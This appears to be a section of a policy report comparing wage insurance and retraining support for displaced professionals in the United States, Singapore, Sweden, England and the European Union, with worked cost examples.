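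There is little direct evidence on whether training or wage insurance works better. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used records from Virginia and found that the two may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance has the advantage of getting people back to work sooner.

### Whether a displaced professional would have qualified

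Most professionals would not have qualified for the American scheme. A 45-year-old was too young, and a 52-year-old accountant who lost her job to software was ineligible because the scheme covered only jobs lost to foreign trade. From 2011 the new job also had to pay no more than $50,000 a year, so even an accountant who lost her job to trade would have received nothing if her salary fell from $100,000 to $80,000. If it fell to $45,000 she would have qualified, but the scheme paid at most $10,000 in total, and she would have been earning $55,000 less every year. Congress let the authority to admit new groups of workers lapse in 2022.

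A version without those limits would still cover only a small part of the loss. The accountant who changes occupation in the earlier example earns $80,000 in the first full year and $81,100 in the second. Half of the gap comes to $10,000 and then $9,450, together about a tenth of the $192,000 lost over the whole period. Finding work three months sooner would be worth about another $20,000. The scheme might also cost the government money, because payments to professionals would be larger and the scheme would break even only if it got them back to work sooner.

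A wage supplement would do nothing for people who never find another job, and in Sweden those people account for most of the largest losses. Athey and colleagues find that Swedish taxes and benefits cushion the hardest-hit workers more than other displaced workers, though less than they used to. A 60-year-old analyst with no job offers needs that kind of support or an earlier pension.

### Singapore and Sweden

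Singapore is unusual in starting its extra support at forty. Since May 2024, every citizen aged forty or over has had S$4,000 of credit to spend on approved courses, in addition to subsidies of up to 90% of the fees. Since 2025, those who take certain full-time courses can also get an allowance of half their average income, capped at S$3,000 a month, for up to 24 months in total.

This allowance directly addresses living costs. A manager who earned S$8,000 a month would get the maximum allowance, which is 37.5% of her old pay. At 2025 exchange rates that is about US$2,300 a month, or US$41,000 over an eighteen-month course. The family in the earlier example, with a mortgage and two children, was US$38,000 short of affording such a course, so the allowance would just have covered the gap.

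Sweden bases its support on work history. People from 27 to their early sixties who have worked for at least eight of the past fourteen years can study full-time for up to 44 weeks, on a grant of up to 80% of their previous pay. The grant stops rising at a salary of roughly SEK 30,000 a month, less than most experienced professionals earn. Students can add a state loan, and many white-collar workers also get a supplement from a fund that employers and unions run. Demand exceeded the budget in the first years, and many applicants waited months for a decision.

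It is early to judge either scheme by its effect on earnings. The first Swedish students began in 2023, and the Singaporean allowance is newer. In Washington State, people earned less in the first year after their courses, but the gains kept growing for most of a decade. If the same holds in Sweden and Singapore, an evaluation in 2026 would understate the benefit.

### Plans in the United States, Britain and the European Union

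The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Department of Labor to fund rapid retraining for people displaced by AI from its existing budget. Congress also extended Pell grants, the main federal aid for students from poorer families, to courses of eight to fifteen weeks, starting in July 2026. The grants depend on family income, usually taken from a tax return from two years earlier, so a recently displaced manager may appear to earn too much unless the college agrees to adjust the figure.

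The government scheduled England's Lifelong Learning Entitlement to begin in January 2027. It offers people up to 60 loans for the equivalent of four years of study, which they can use for single modules as well as whole degrees. Most professionals have already used three of the four years on their first degree.

The European Union's Globalisation Adjustment Fund pays for training and job-search help after large layoffs, including those that automation causes. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed letting the fund help workers before they lose their jobs. The fund normally requires at least 200 redundancies, so it could help the staff of a bank that closes a department, but not an editor whose publisher cuts one post.
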